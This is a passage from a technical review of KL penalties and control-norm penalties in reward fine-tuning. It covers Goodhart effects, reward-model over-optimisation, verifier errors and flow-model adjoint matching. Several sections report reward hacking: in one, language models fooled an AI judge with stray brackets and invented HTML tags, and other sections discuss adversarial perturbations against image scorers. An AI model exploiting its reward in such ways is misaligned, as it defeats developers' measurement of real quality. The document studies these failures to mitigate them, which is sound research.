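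The heavy-tailed case is less alarming in practice, partly because the theorem shows that a bad low-KL model exists, not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and KL would keep rising. They see more danger when developers hold the KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs, because the model can then raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme instead of more frequent. They also found that Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 random token sequences were harder to classify but consistent with light tails.

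Bounded rewards, such as the OCR reward, which never exceeds 1, rule out catastrophic Goodhart. Clipping an unbounded reward has the same effect, but it can cause other problems if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are. A bounded reward can still make rare outputs worth the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, a one-in-a-billion output can make up 1% of outputs if β is below about 0.06.

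### No notion of distance

KL divergence compares the probabilities of outputs but does not account for how similar the outputs are. Moving probability from a picture of a dog to a slightly brighter version incurs the same penalty as moving it to a picture of a cat, if the two are equally probable under the base model. As a result, a reward for small details can change what the model draws.

Beyler and Bach demonstrate this with a base model that generates points in the plane. Half come from a round Gaussian centred at (−m, 0) with variance σ₁², and half from one centred at (m, 0) with a larger variance σ₂². The reward is −x₂²/2, where x₂ is the height above the horizontal axis, so points score higher the closer they are to it. Both centres already lie on the axis, so a model could raise the reward just by flattening each cluster.

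The tilt does flatten them, but it also changes their sizes. Write a for 1/β. Within a cluster of variance σ², the tilt multiplies the vertical density by exp(−a·x₂²/2), which gives

exp(−x₂²/(2σ²)) · exp(−a·x₂²/2) = exp(−x₂²(1 + aσ²)/(2σ²)).

This is a Gaussian curve of the same height at the centre, but narrower by a factor of √(1 + aσ²). The area under it, which is the cluster's share before normalisation, shrinks by the same factor. The wider cluster therefore loses more, and two clusters that began equal end in the ratio

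narrow : wide = √( (1 + aσ₂²) / (1 + aσ₁²) ).

The distance between the clusters, 2m, does not appear. With the variances that Beyler and Bach use in their experiment, σ₁² = 0.25 and σ₂² = 0.5, the shares are:

| a = 1/β | Ratio | Narrow cluster | Wide cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 1.31 | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| 100 | 1.40 | 58.3% | 41.7% |
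| Limit | 1.41 | 58.6% | 41.4% |

In the limit, all points in both clusters lie on the axis and have the maximum reward, but the imbalance remains. If the wide cluster's centre is also one unit off the axis, the narrow cluster's share tends to 79%.

These shifts are modest, but they compound as the number of dimensions grows. If the reward penalised 20 coordinates in the same way, the ratio would be raised to the 20th power. At a = 1, it would be 6.2 instead of 1.1, and the narrow cluster would receive 86% of the outputs. Images have many thousands of coordinates, although they do not vary independently.

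Beyler and Bach found the same effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, when they used adjoint matching to reward average brightness. At an average brightness of 0.176, 18.0% of the model's digits were zeros and 3.4% were ones, whereas each digit makes up between 9% and 11% of the training data. A one has few white pixels, so turning ones into zeros is an easy way to raise the brightness. They reduced the imbalance by making the penalty stronger early in generation, when the model determines which digit to draw.

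A penalty based on distance has the opposite weakness. Beyler and Bach consider the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Penalising this distance would roughly preserve the share of each digit, but the smallest change that makes an image brighter is to turn its black background grey. A KL penalty prevents that because the base model never generates grey backgrounds.

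Transfer between modes is not always a mistake. If people prefer photographs to paintings, a model that draws more photographs is optimising the reward as intended. The transfer is a fault when the reward is meaningful only for comparing similar outputs. For example, a one is darker than a zero, but that does not make it a worse digit. Even then, the fault is a loss of balance between digits, and each individual digit may look fine.

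### Over-optimisation and early stopping

It is also unclear whether the KL penalty does anything that stopping training sooner would not. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) raised this doubt in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which studied how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3-style language models against the proxies, using either the RL method PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

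The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL from the starting model, simple curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d · (A − B·d)
- RL: d · (A − B·log d)

The constants A and B depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

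"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses no KL penalty in most of its RL experiments. Adding penalties of various strengths left all the runs on the same curve of gold score against KL. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve, so the paper compares its effect to early stopping. At a given KL, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores.

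Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. PPO's trust region also restrained their runs without a KL penalty. Early stopping is itself useful if one knows when to stop. Gao and colleagues also found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for another.

Later studies reproduced the curve more consistently than the finding about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports Gao and colleagues' finding about the penalty. In that experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained against a judge (a language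 model that grades replies), and a stronger judge evaluated the results. The model exploited the training judge about as much with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 as with no KL penalty.

A KL penalty can do more than early stopping, although it does not always. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using a learned reward and early stopping in every run. With early stopping alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies beat the reference replies 21.7% of the time. Adding a tuned KL penalty raised this to 27.6%, and raised the 3-billion-parameter model's rate from 44.2% to 52.8%. In image generation, Liu and colleagues' OCR runs with and without the penalty reached almost the same text accuracy, but only the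 unpenalised run lost image quality. Stopping that run early could have matched the penalised run only if nearly all of the quality loss came during the last hundredth of accuracy gained.

If the KL has a safe limit, developers need some way to set it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. They treat the possible replies as independent draws from a Gaussian and prove that the gain in true reward is at most about

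σ · √( 2 · min(K, log(pM)) ),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K passes log(pM), allowing more KL cannot raise this limit, and the model risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The logarithm makes data an expensive way to buy room, since a hundred times as many comparisons justify only 4.6 more nats. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They optimised by best-of-n or by tilting, so the results leave open how well the rule carries over to RL.

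### A fixed anchor blocks good changes too

The exponential tilt preserves the base model's shortcomings along with its variety. If two outputs are equally good and the base model produces one a thousand times less often, so does the optimal fine-tuned model. He et al. consider this a failure because the base model is usually worse than what fine-tuning could achieve. They add that as the model improves and moves further from the base model, the penalty can dominate the training loss and slow learning. In a small experiment on a mixture of Gaussians, a large β kept the reward from rising, and a small β led to mode collapse.

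The dispute has gone furthest in language models trained with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each reply, for example by comparing its final answer with the known solution. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL term for such tasks, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for dropping the term, which is that it is too conservative for models that need to learn long chains of reasoning. A checker also seems to need less protection against reward hacking than a learned reward does.

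Ackermann and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one set of runs a rule checked the answer and its format. In the other, a small language model that could see the correct answer judged correctness. The table shows accuracy on test problems:

| Reward and model size | Base model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
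| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model collapsed without a penalty, and the KL penalty prevented this. Ackermann and colleagues saw unpenalised models adding stray brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge. The last column shows their own alternative, which penalises the size of the training gradient to steer the model away from sharp peaks in the reward. It did best in all four settings, though they warn that it could favour an exploit on a broad, flat peak.

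Rule-based checkers also make mistakes, and *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies what happens when a checker accepts some wrong answers. With a pass/fail reward, the tilt multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a given prompt by the same factor. So if 13% of the base model's accepted answers to that prompt are wrong, 13% of the fine-tuned model's accepted answers are wrong too, at any β. The fine-tuned model gives accepted answers more often, both the correct ones and the wrong ones.

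Without the KL penalty, the share of accepted answers that are wrong can rise or fall. Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on single-digit multiplication, using a checker that also accepted certain planted wrong answers. When each wrong answer passed on only one of the 64 problems, this share fell from about 13% to 2.5%. Because all the problems share the same weights, the checker's rejection of an answer on the other 63 problems lowered that answer's probability on every problem. When the same wrong answer passed on every problem, there were no rejections to lower its probability, and its share rose by 66 percentage points in runs with GRPO.

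A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the base model's share in both cases. In the first case, raising β to 0.3 brought the wrong answers back and cut true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In the second case, the same pull is a safeguard. Li and colleagues used a tiny model and planted the errors themselves, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how common either case is in large models.

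The effect on variety is also in dispute. Researchers measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes growing evidence that training with verifiable rewards improves pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k, sometimes below the base model's level. If the checker were correct, the exact KL optimum could not fall below the base model's pass@k on its training problems, because the tilt never lowers the chance of a correct answer. The decline must then come from training that stops short of that optimum or aims at a different one. Li and colleagues describe one way variety can decline without a penalty. When two answers to a problem are equally correct, gradient training raises the probability of the more common one faster, which widens the gap between them.

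This seems to favour keeping the penalty, but *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists removing it among the remedies others have proposed for lost variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximising average reward. A KL penalty can counteract this cause but not remove it, and only with careful tuning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) instead attributes the loss to training for too long. On that account, models learn to solve new problems, but later updates hide the gain by concentrating on answers the models already give.

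These comparisons depend on how the KL penalty is implemented. Shah and colleagues found that penalties with a correct gradient led to better results than those with a biased one, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. GRPO's usual KL term has a biased gradient, so a run that improves without it is weak evidence against KL penalties in general. Shah and colleagues also found that a KL penalty can stabilise asynchronous training, in which the model learns from samples that its older versions generated.

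Developers can also keep the penalty and move its anchor. Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets, which replace the base model in the KL term with the current model at regular intervals. In theory, i rounds of training to the optimum give the same result as a single round with β divided by i, because each round multiplies the distribution by exp(reward/β) again. In practice, Pythia 1B, a small open language model, summarised Reddit posts better with resets. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed anchor, and no value of β made the fixed anchor perform as well as resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the later part of each round, when the model settles into regions where the reward model is more accurate. However, resets made no difference to Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the same task, and on AlpacaFarm they beat a fixed anchor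 for only the smallest of three models.

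## Penalising an increasing function of the control norm

For a noisy sampler, the KL penalty grows with the square of the control, a rule that comes from the formula for the divergence between two Gaussians. Without noise, that formula no longer applies, and developers can choose how fast the penalty grows. Guo and colleagues proposed doing so in May 2026. Their method fine-tunes a flow model as an ODE and minimises, on average over the starting noise,

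∫₀¹ f(‖u(x_t, t)‖) dt − r(x₁), with dx/dt = v_base(x, t) + u(x, t).

The control u is the fine-tuned velocity minus the base velocity, and its norm ‖u‖ is its length, computed over all the values in the image. The function f is increasing, so larger changes are penalised more, and strictly convex, so each equal increase in the norm adds more to the penalty than the last. The penalty is not an f-divergence, despite the letter f. It is defined as a sum over time, so training can compute it step by step, as it can the KL penalty.

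Guo and colleagues thought the usual quadratic cost concentrates too much of the change in the steps where the adjoint is largest. They also wanted to avoid the memoryless noise schedule, whose very strong early noise made their training unstable, and to train the model without noise, as developers normally run it.

*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (Liu, Xiao et al., 2025) had already fine-tuned a flow model without noise using a quadratic penalty, so the new element is the general function f.

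### The optimal control

Let V(x, t) be the lowest remaining cost that any control can achieve from the noisy image x at time t. At the optimum, the adjoint a is the gradient of V. Applying a control u for a short time h adds f(‖u‖)·h to the penalty and shifts the image by an extra h·u, which changes the remaining cost by about h·(a·u). The best control therefore minimises

f(‖u‖) + a·u.

Among controls of a given length s, the second term is lowest when u points directly against a, where it equals −‖a‖·s. That leaves a choice of s to minimise f(s) − ‖a‖·s, and setting the derivative to zero gives f′(s) = ‖a‖. The optimal control is therefore

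u* = −(f′)⁻¹(‖a‖) · a/‖a‖.

The model should change in the direction that most improves the outcome, up to the point where a slightly larger change would increase the penalty as much as it improves the outcome.

The theorem of Guo and colleagues assumes that f is continuously differentiable, strictly convex and increasing. Strict convexity makes f′ increasing and therefore invertible, but the formula also requires f′ to reach the value ‖a‖, which these assumptions do not guarantee. For example, f(s) = √(1 + s²) satisfies them, but its slope never reaches 1, so when the adjoint is longer than 1, a larger control is always better and no optimum exists. The slope of f(s) = s + s²/2 is at least 1, so the best control is zero wherever the adjoint is shorter than 1. This could be useful because it would leave the model unchanged wherever changing it would gain little reward.

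The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. If the reward has several peaks, several paths can satisfy it, and some may be only locally optimal.

For a given adjoint, f affects only the length of the control. It cannot favour a real improvement over an exploit that raises the proxy reward equally fast, but it can redistribute the change between moments in generation and between images.

### Powers of the norm

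The family that Guo and colleagues test is

f(s) = s^p / (pλ), with p > 1,

where λ sets the strength of the reward relative to the penalty, much as 1/β does for KL. The slope is s^(p−1)/λ, so the optimal control has length

‖u*‖ = (λ‖a‖)^(1/(p−1)).

With λ = 1, adjoints of three different lengths give these controls:

| p | ‖a‖ = 1/64 | ‖a‖ = 1 | ‖a‖ = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0002 | 1 | 4,096 |
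| 2 | 0.016 | 1 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 1 | 2.3 |

Raising p narrows the range of control lengths. At p = 2, an adjoint 64 times as long gives a control 64 times as long, but at p = 6 the control is only 2.3 times as long. This is because a higher power penalises small controls much less and large ones much more. Raising p from 2 to 6 increases the penalty on a control of length 2 from 2 to 10.7, and reduces the penalty on one of length 0.1 from 0.005 to less than a millionth.

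As p approaches 1, the control shrinks to zero wherever λ‖a‖ is below 1 and grows without limit wherever λ‖a‖ is above 1. At p = 1, the penalty is proportional to the total length of the correction, however the model spreads it over time, so the optimal control applies the whole correction at the moment when ‖a‖ is largest. The theorem excludes this case because f is then linear.

As p goes to infinity with λ = 1, the control has length 1 wherever the adjoint is not zero. The penalty becomes a hard cap, zero for lengths below 1 and infinite for lengths above it. If λ^(1/(p−1)) tends to some number c instead, the cap is c. Every image then changes at the same speed at every moment, regardless of how much its reward could increase.

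This compression could plausibly help against reward hacking. A very steep reward gradient may be a sign of a sharp peak where the scorer is wrong, and penalising a high power of the control norm limits how strongly the model can follow that gradient. Liu, Xiao and colleagues impose a similar but cruder limit by keeping the quadratic penalty and clipping the reward gradients in each training batch at the 80th percentile of their lengths.

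A high power has the drawback of also turning very short adjoints, whose direction may be mostly noise, into sizeable controls. At p = 6, an adjoint of length 1/64 produces a control nearly half as long as an adjoint of length 1 does. Images with almost nothing left to gain therefore keep changing.

The effect of λ also depends on the power. Doubling the control requires multiplying λ by 2 at p = 2, by 8 at p = 4 and by 32 at p = 6. In tests on the image model SiT-XL/2, Guo and colleagues set λ to 10⁵ for the quadratic penalty and tried values from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁹ for the sixth power, a range that changes the control by a factor of only 40 for a given adjoint. The right λ depends on the reward too. With a quadratic cost, Liu, Xiao and colleagues set the equivalent parameter to 50,000 for the aesthetic score, 500,000 for PickScore and 30 million for HPSv2.

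### Spreading the control over time

The adjoint changes during generation, so p also affects when the model departs from its base. Guo and colleagues work this out for a one-dimensional flow from noise with standard deviation σ to data with standard deviation 1. At time t, the noisy samples have variance

D(t) = (1 − t)²σ² + t².

If σ is large, the base flow squeezes the samples together as it runs, and it shrinks any early push along with them. When σ = 5, a push at the start has only a fifth of its original size by the end. The adjoint is correspondingly short early on, with a length proportional to 1/√D(t), and it peaks at t* = σ²/(1 + σ²). Relative to its peak, the optimal control has strength

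R_p(t) = ( D(t*) / D(t) )^(1/(2(p−1))).

For σ = 5 the peak is at t = 0.96, and the formula gives:

| Time | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The curve peaks in the same place at every power but flattens as the power increases. A quadratic penalty barely changes the early steps, whereas a sixth-power penalty changes them almost as much as the late ones.

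Setting σ = 5 may overstate the effect in practice. Real flow models start from noise with standard deviation 1, so σ is best understood as the ratio of the noise's spread to the spread of some feature of the data. For a feature that varies as much as the noise, σ is 1, the control peaks halfway through, and its relative strength at the start is already 0.71 with a quadratic penalty. Beyler and Bach note that the fine details of natural images have much smaller magnitudes than the coarse structure, so the example with σ = 5 describes texture better than layout.

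Flattening the curve may also have a drawback, because a high power shifts more of the change to the early steps, where flow models settle the broad content of an image. Guo and colleagues see flattening as useful mainly in combination with truncation, which leaves those early steps out of training.

### Deterministic adjoint matching

The training algorithm follows the adjoint matching of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, with the noise removed and a different regression target. The adjoint at t = 1 is minus the gradient of the reward, and the backward pass now involves only the base velocity:

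a_{t−h} = a_t + h·Jᵀa_t,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the base velocity with respect to the noisy image. The target for the difference between the fine-tuned and base velocities is

−(λ‖a_t‖)^(1/(p−1)) · a_t/‖a_t‖.

The power p appears only in this target, so changing it adds almost no computation.

The backward pass uses the lean adjoint, which omits the terms that describe how the control would change if the noisy image were slightly different. Without noise, these terms cancel exactly on every path at the optimum, not just on average, because the optimality condition holds at every point along the path.

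Liu, Xiao and colleagues give a further justification for the quadratic case. If the control is a fixed schedule for each starting noise and does not react to the image, the lean adjoint has no such reaction to ignore, so it is the exact gradient of the remaining cost even before training reaches the optimum. Since the starting noise determines the whole path, the best schedule and the best reactive control achieve the same cost.

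Their own method avoids the backward pass. They train a second network to predict the gradient of V, starting from a rough guess. To get this guess, they extrapolate the noisy image to a finished one in a single step and take the reward gradient there. They argue that carrying an adjoint backwards is computationally demanding in large models and accumulates numerical errors. In their tests with the aesthetic score on Stable Diffusion 3, a version that used the adjoint reached a lower reward than their method, with about half the diversity.

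### Truncation

Guo and colleagues reduce the computation by carrying the adjoint back through only the last few steps and training only on those. With FLUX.2-Klein-4B, which generates an image in 20 steps, a full update took 345 seconds, and an update that used only the final step took 32 seconds. The speedup is less than twentyfold because generating the images still requires all 20 steps.

The formula for the optimal control still holds for a shortened problem that begins at some time τ, if the distribution of noisy images at τ is fixed. Measurements on SiT-XL/2 suggested that little would be lost by starting later, since even after 250 rounds of full-length training, steps before about t = 0.3 had accumulated less control than later ones. The best starting point must still be found by trial and error, and Guo and colleagues leave a principled rule for choosing it to future work.

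With truncation to a single step, adjoint matching closely resembles DRaFT-1, which also passes the reward gradient back through only the last step. But DRaFT-1 keeps updating the model as long as the reward gradient is nonzero, whereas truncated adjoint matching trains the network towards a control with a specific norm and corrects it if it overshoots.

That pull applies only at the time steps included in the loss. Beyler and Bach object that leaving out the early steps does not keep the model equal to the base model at those steps. One network computes the velocity at every time, so training it on late steps can also change its early output, and no penalty counteracts the change. Developers could prevent this by running the base network until τ and the fine-tuned network afterwards, but they would have to store both. Guo and colleagues use the fine-tuned network throughout.

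### The squared norm without noise

The quadratic choice f(s) = s²/2, which Guo and colleagues describe as the one that corresponds to KL regularisation, does so for a noisy sampler but not for the deterministic one they train. Without noise, any change to a path makes the KL divergence between paths infinite, while the quadratic cost stays finite.

The finished images can still have a finite KL divergence, and Liu, Xiao and colleagues derive an exact formula for it:

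KL(images) = −E ∫ [ u·∇log q_t + ∇·u ] dt,

where q_t is the base model's distribution of noisy images at time t and E averages over the fine-tuned model's paths. The first term is positive when the control moves images towards regions that the base model considers improbable. The second involves the divergence of the control, ∇·u, which is negative where the control squeezes nearby images together. Neither term is the squared norm of u.

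The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose fine-tuning moves every value in an image almost all the way to the nearest multiple of 0.01. No value changes by more than 0.005, so the squared norm is tiny. But the outputs cluster around the points of a fine grid, and the KL divergence grows without limit as the clusters tighten. Liu, Xiao and colleagues use the squared norm as a proxy because the divergence term takes a lot of computation to estimate. They argue from the quality of their samples that the missing term probably stays small in practice.

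The optimum also doesn't match the exponential tilt. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) points out that the bias away from the tilt is largest when the starting noise fully determines the image, which is the case here. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but accept it, since they regard the tilt as too restrictive a goal for fine-tuning and report faster convergence without the early noise. It still changes how to interpret their experiments, because a comparison between p = 2 and p = 6 under this method is between two penalties of the same new kind, neither of which is KL.

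### The penalty as a transport cost

The case where the base velocity is zero shows most clearly what the new penalty measures. Each sample starts at a point x and stays there unless the control moves it. Suppose the control takes it to y. Because f is convex, moving at a steady speed is cheapest, and because f is increasing, a straight line is cheapest. In symbols,

∫₀¹ f(‖u‖) dt ≥ f( ∫₀¹ ‖u‖ dt ) ≥ f(‖y − x‖),

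and a constant control u = y − x achieves the lower bound. The whole problem then reduces to one choice for each sample, which goes to the point y that maximises

r(y) − f(‖y − x‖).

This is a transport cost, a penalty on each sample that depends on how far it moves. The optimum maximises the expected reward minus the lowest average cost of transporting the base distribution to the new one. With p = 2, that lowest cost is proportional to the squared Wasserstein distance, which other methods estimate and penalise directly.

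Optimal transport theory extends this interpretation to a base model that does move. *Stochastic control liaisons* (2020) describes how a control problem with a quadratic cost becomes an optimal transport problem as the noise vanishes. *On the relation between optimal transport and Schrödinger bridges* (Chen, Georgiou and Pavon, 2014) studies a version in which the samples already have their own dynamics and only departures from those dynamics are penalised. Both works fix the final distribution in advance, whereas in fine-tuning the reward determines it, but the penalty on movement is the same. For a flow model, the penalty therefore measures how much steering it takes to turn the image that a given starting noise would have produced into a different one.

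### What a transport cost protects

No source tests these consequences directly, so what follows is inference from the formulas.

A transport cost preserves the balance between kinds of output when they are far apart. Suppose the base model produces cats and dogs equally often, the two are 10 units apart, and the proxy scores dogs higher by 1. A KL penalty with β = 1 would raise the share of dogs to 73%, whatever the distance. Under the transport cost with p = 2 and λ = 1, turning a cat into a dog adds a penalty of 50 but raises the proxy score by only 1, so no cats become dogs and the shares stay equal. At p = 6, the penalty would be about 167,000.

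The same thing happens in Beyler and Bach's example of two clusters of points, where the reward favours points near the horizontal axis. If the wide cluster has twice the variance of the narrow one, the exponential tilt can raise the narrow cluster's share from 50% to as much as 58.6%. With a quadratic transport cost, each point at height x₂ moves straight towards the axis, to height x₂/(1 + λ). Both clusters flatten, and each keeps half of the points.

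With a power higher than 2, points closer to the axis move a larger fraction of the way to it. At λ = 1, the quadratic cost halves every height. With p = 4, a point at height 0.1 moves 99% of the way to the axis, one at height 1 moves 68%, and one at height 3 moves 40%.

In a real flow model this protection is weaker, because the base velocity is not zero. If the flow carries some starting noises to cats and others to dogs, a sample near the dividing line needs only a small push early on, and the base flow then takes it the rest of the way. The penalty covers only the push. A bound that Liu, Xiao and colleagues prove allows for this amplification:

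W₂² ≤ e^(2L+1) · E ∫ ‖u‖² dt,

where W₂ is the Wasserstein distance between the final distributions and L limits how quickly the base velocity can vary from one point to the next. With L = 1 the factor in front is about 20, but with L = 5 it is about 60,000, which leaves the bound with little force. Truncation should help here, since by the last few steps most samples are well away from any dividing line. The untrained drift in early steps that Beyler and Bach describe could still undo some of the benefit.

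A more serious gap is that the penalty does little to prevent small changes that fool the scorer. It depends on how far a sample moves, not on whether the base model would ever produce the result. In a 256 × 256 colour image with values between 0 and 1, changing every value by 1/255, which few people would notice, moves the image a distance of 1.7. Turning a black patch of 64 × 64 pixels white moves it a distance of 111. The penalty for the visible change is about 4,000 times as large at p = 2 and 67 billion times as large at p = 6.

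Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that reward models are neural networks and so vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs altered in ways that mislead the network. A transport cost barely discourages such alterations when they are small. If developers choose λ at each power so that a move of some typical length always incurs the same penalty, raising p reduces the penalty on every shorter move. Higher powers therefore protect better against wholesale changes of content but worse against subtle exploits.

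For the same reason, the penalty does little to keep outputs plausible. It permits images that the base model would never generate, such as handwritten digits on grey backgrounds, as long as they are close to ordinary ones.

Two practical matters complicate this analysis. First, a single network produces the controls for all images, so it may fail to learn perturbations specific to each image, although it could still learn a pattern that fools the scorer on every image. Second, Stable Diffusion 3 and similar models generate a compressed representation that a decoder turns into pixels. The penalty measures distance in the compressed space, where a small change may still be visible in the decoded image.

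### Putting the noise back

A noisy sampler with a non-quadratic penalty might combine some of these advantages. The theory of Guo and colleagues covers general penalties only without noise, and their regression would have to be changed for a noisy sampler. With noise, the same noisy image can lead to many different final images, so its adjoint varies between runs. The correct control depends on the average adjoint, but regression onto the targets finds the average target, which differs from the correct control unless f is quadratic.

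For example, suppose p = 4 and λ = 1, and the adjoint at some point has length 1 in half of the runs and 27 in the other half, always in the same direction. The targets have lengths 1 and 3, so regression gives a control of length 2. But the average adjoint has length 14, so the correct control has length 14^(1/3), or about 2.4.

Domingo-Enrich and Han (2026), in *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle*, derive a loss without this error. They train the network to minimise the penalty plus the predicted effect of the control on the remaining cost. For a penalty of the form f(‖u‖), the part that depends on the control is

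f(‖u‖) + σ(t)·(a·u),

where a is the lean adjoint from a single run and u is the control already divided by σ. The adjoint enters this expression only as a multiplier, so averaging over runs gives the right answer. The result holds for any convex running cost, provided that the noise level depends only on time. Any control at which the expected loss has zero gradient then satisfies the optimality condition, and it is the optimal control if the underlying equation for V has a unique solution. In general the best control has no explicit formula, so training has to minimise the loss numerically.

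With noise, a high power would also limit the KL divergence. By Jensen's inequality, for any p of at least 2,

KL(paths) ≤ ½ · ( E ∫ ‖u‖^p dt )^(2/p).

If the sixth power of the control norm averages 64, for instance, the KL between paths is at most 2 nats. The model would then be penalised for moving into regions that the base model rarely visits, which the deterministic version does not ensure. However, the optimum would generally not be the exponential tilt, and the combination remains a theoretical possibility. Domingo-Enrich and Han keep a quadratic cost in their experiments and test a different extension, in which the noise depends on the current state.

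## What experiments with polynomial norms found

Guo and colleagues tested penalties on the second, fourth and sixth powers of the control norm, which they call orders 2, 4 and 6. Their penalised models stayed closer to the base model than models trained without a penalty. The evidence that higher orders improve on order 2 is much weaker and comes mostly from one pair of runs.

### Two models and one reward

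The smaller model, SiT-XL/2, has 675 million parameters. It generates images of objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as a tiger cat or a forklift, in 50 sampling steps. FLUX.2-Klein-4B generates images from written prompts in 20 steps. Guo and colleagues trained both on HPSv2 at a resolution of 256 × 256 pixels and varied how many of the last sampling steps they trained on.

The experiments compared the proposed method with two methods that have no penalty, DRaFT-1 and ReFL. ReFL passes the reward gradient back through one step, chosen at random from the last ten on SiT (ReFL-10) and the last five on FLUX (ReFL-5).

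### Reward scores on SiT

The table gives the SiT results, with ten trained steps for each order. Training used HPSv2 as the reward and did not use the other three scorers. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its caption.

| Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIPScore | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.183 | −0.658 | 0.239 | 0.190 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.296 | 0.266 | 0.260 | 0.200 |
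| ReFL-10 | 0.297 | 0.282 | 0.265 | 0.200 |
| Order 2 | 0.316 | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.204 |
| Order 4 | 0.328 | 0.574 | 0.269 | 0.206 |
| Order 6 | 0.329 | 0.535 | 0.269 | 0.207 |

Each average covers 2,000 images, two per class. HPSv2 scores vary by about 0.04 from image to image, so the standard error of each average is about 0.001. The gap between the quadratic and the higher orders is much larger than that, but the gap between orders 4 and 6 is not.

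This calculation ignores differences between training runs, which Guo and colleagues do not quantify. They can be large. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), which compares several ways of rewarding image models, win rates on HPSv2.1 (an update of HPSv2) had a standard deviation of 4.4 to 5.9 percentage points between random seeds.

The SiT tables include no diversity figures, which makes their HPSv2 scores harder to interpret. Weakening any penalty tends to raise the proxy reward, so a higher score with order 6 could mean that it is a better penalty or just a weaker one.

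Truncation also explains part of the gap. With 15 trained steps instead of 10, the quadratic penalty reached 0.324 on HPSv2 and 0.522 on ImageReward, close to the results for order 6. Guo and colleagues report scores for orders 4 and 6 only at 10 steps.

Removing the sampling noise made little difference in the truncated runs. With ten steps and a quadratic penalty, the noisy sampler scored 0.319 and the deterministic one 0.316. Over all 50 steps the deterministic sampler did better, at 0.290 against 0.279, but both samplers scored lower than in the ten-step runs.

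Guo and colleagues also measured the control at each sampling step. In full-length training, control under the quadratic penalty dropped sharply near the end of generation, while control under the order-6 penalty remained substantial through the last step. This fits the prediction that a higher power spreads the control more evenly over time.

### The reward scale matters as much as the order

Guo and colleagues set the reward scale λ separately for each order. The quadratic runs used 10⁵, and the best results came from 10¹³ for order 4 and 10¹⁵ for order 6. They tried three values for each of the higher orders:

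| Order | λ | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10¹¹ | 0.309 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 10¹³ | 0.328 | 0.574 |
| 4 | 10¹⁵ | 0.326 | 0.491 |
| 6 | 10¹¹ | 0.327 | 0.531 |
| 6 | 10¹⁵ | 0.329 | 0.535 |
| 6 | 10¹⁹ | 0.328 | 0.497 |

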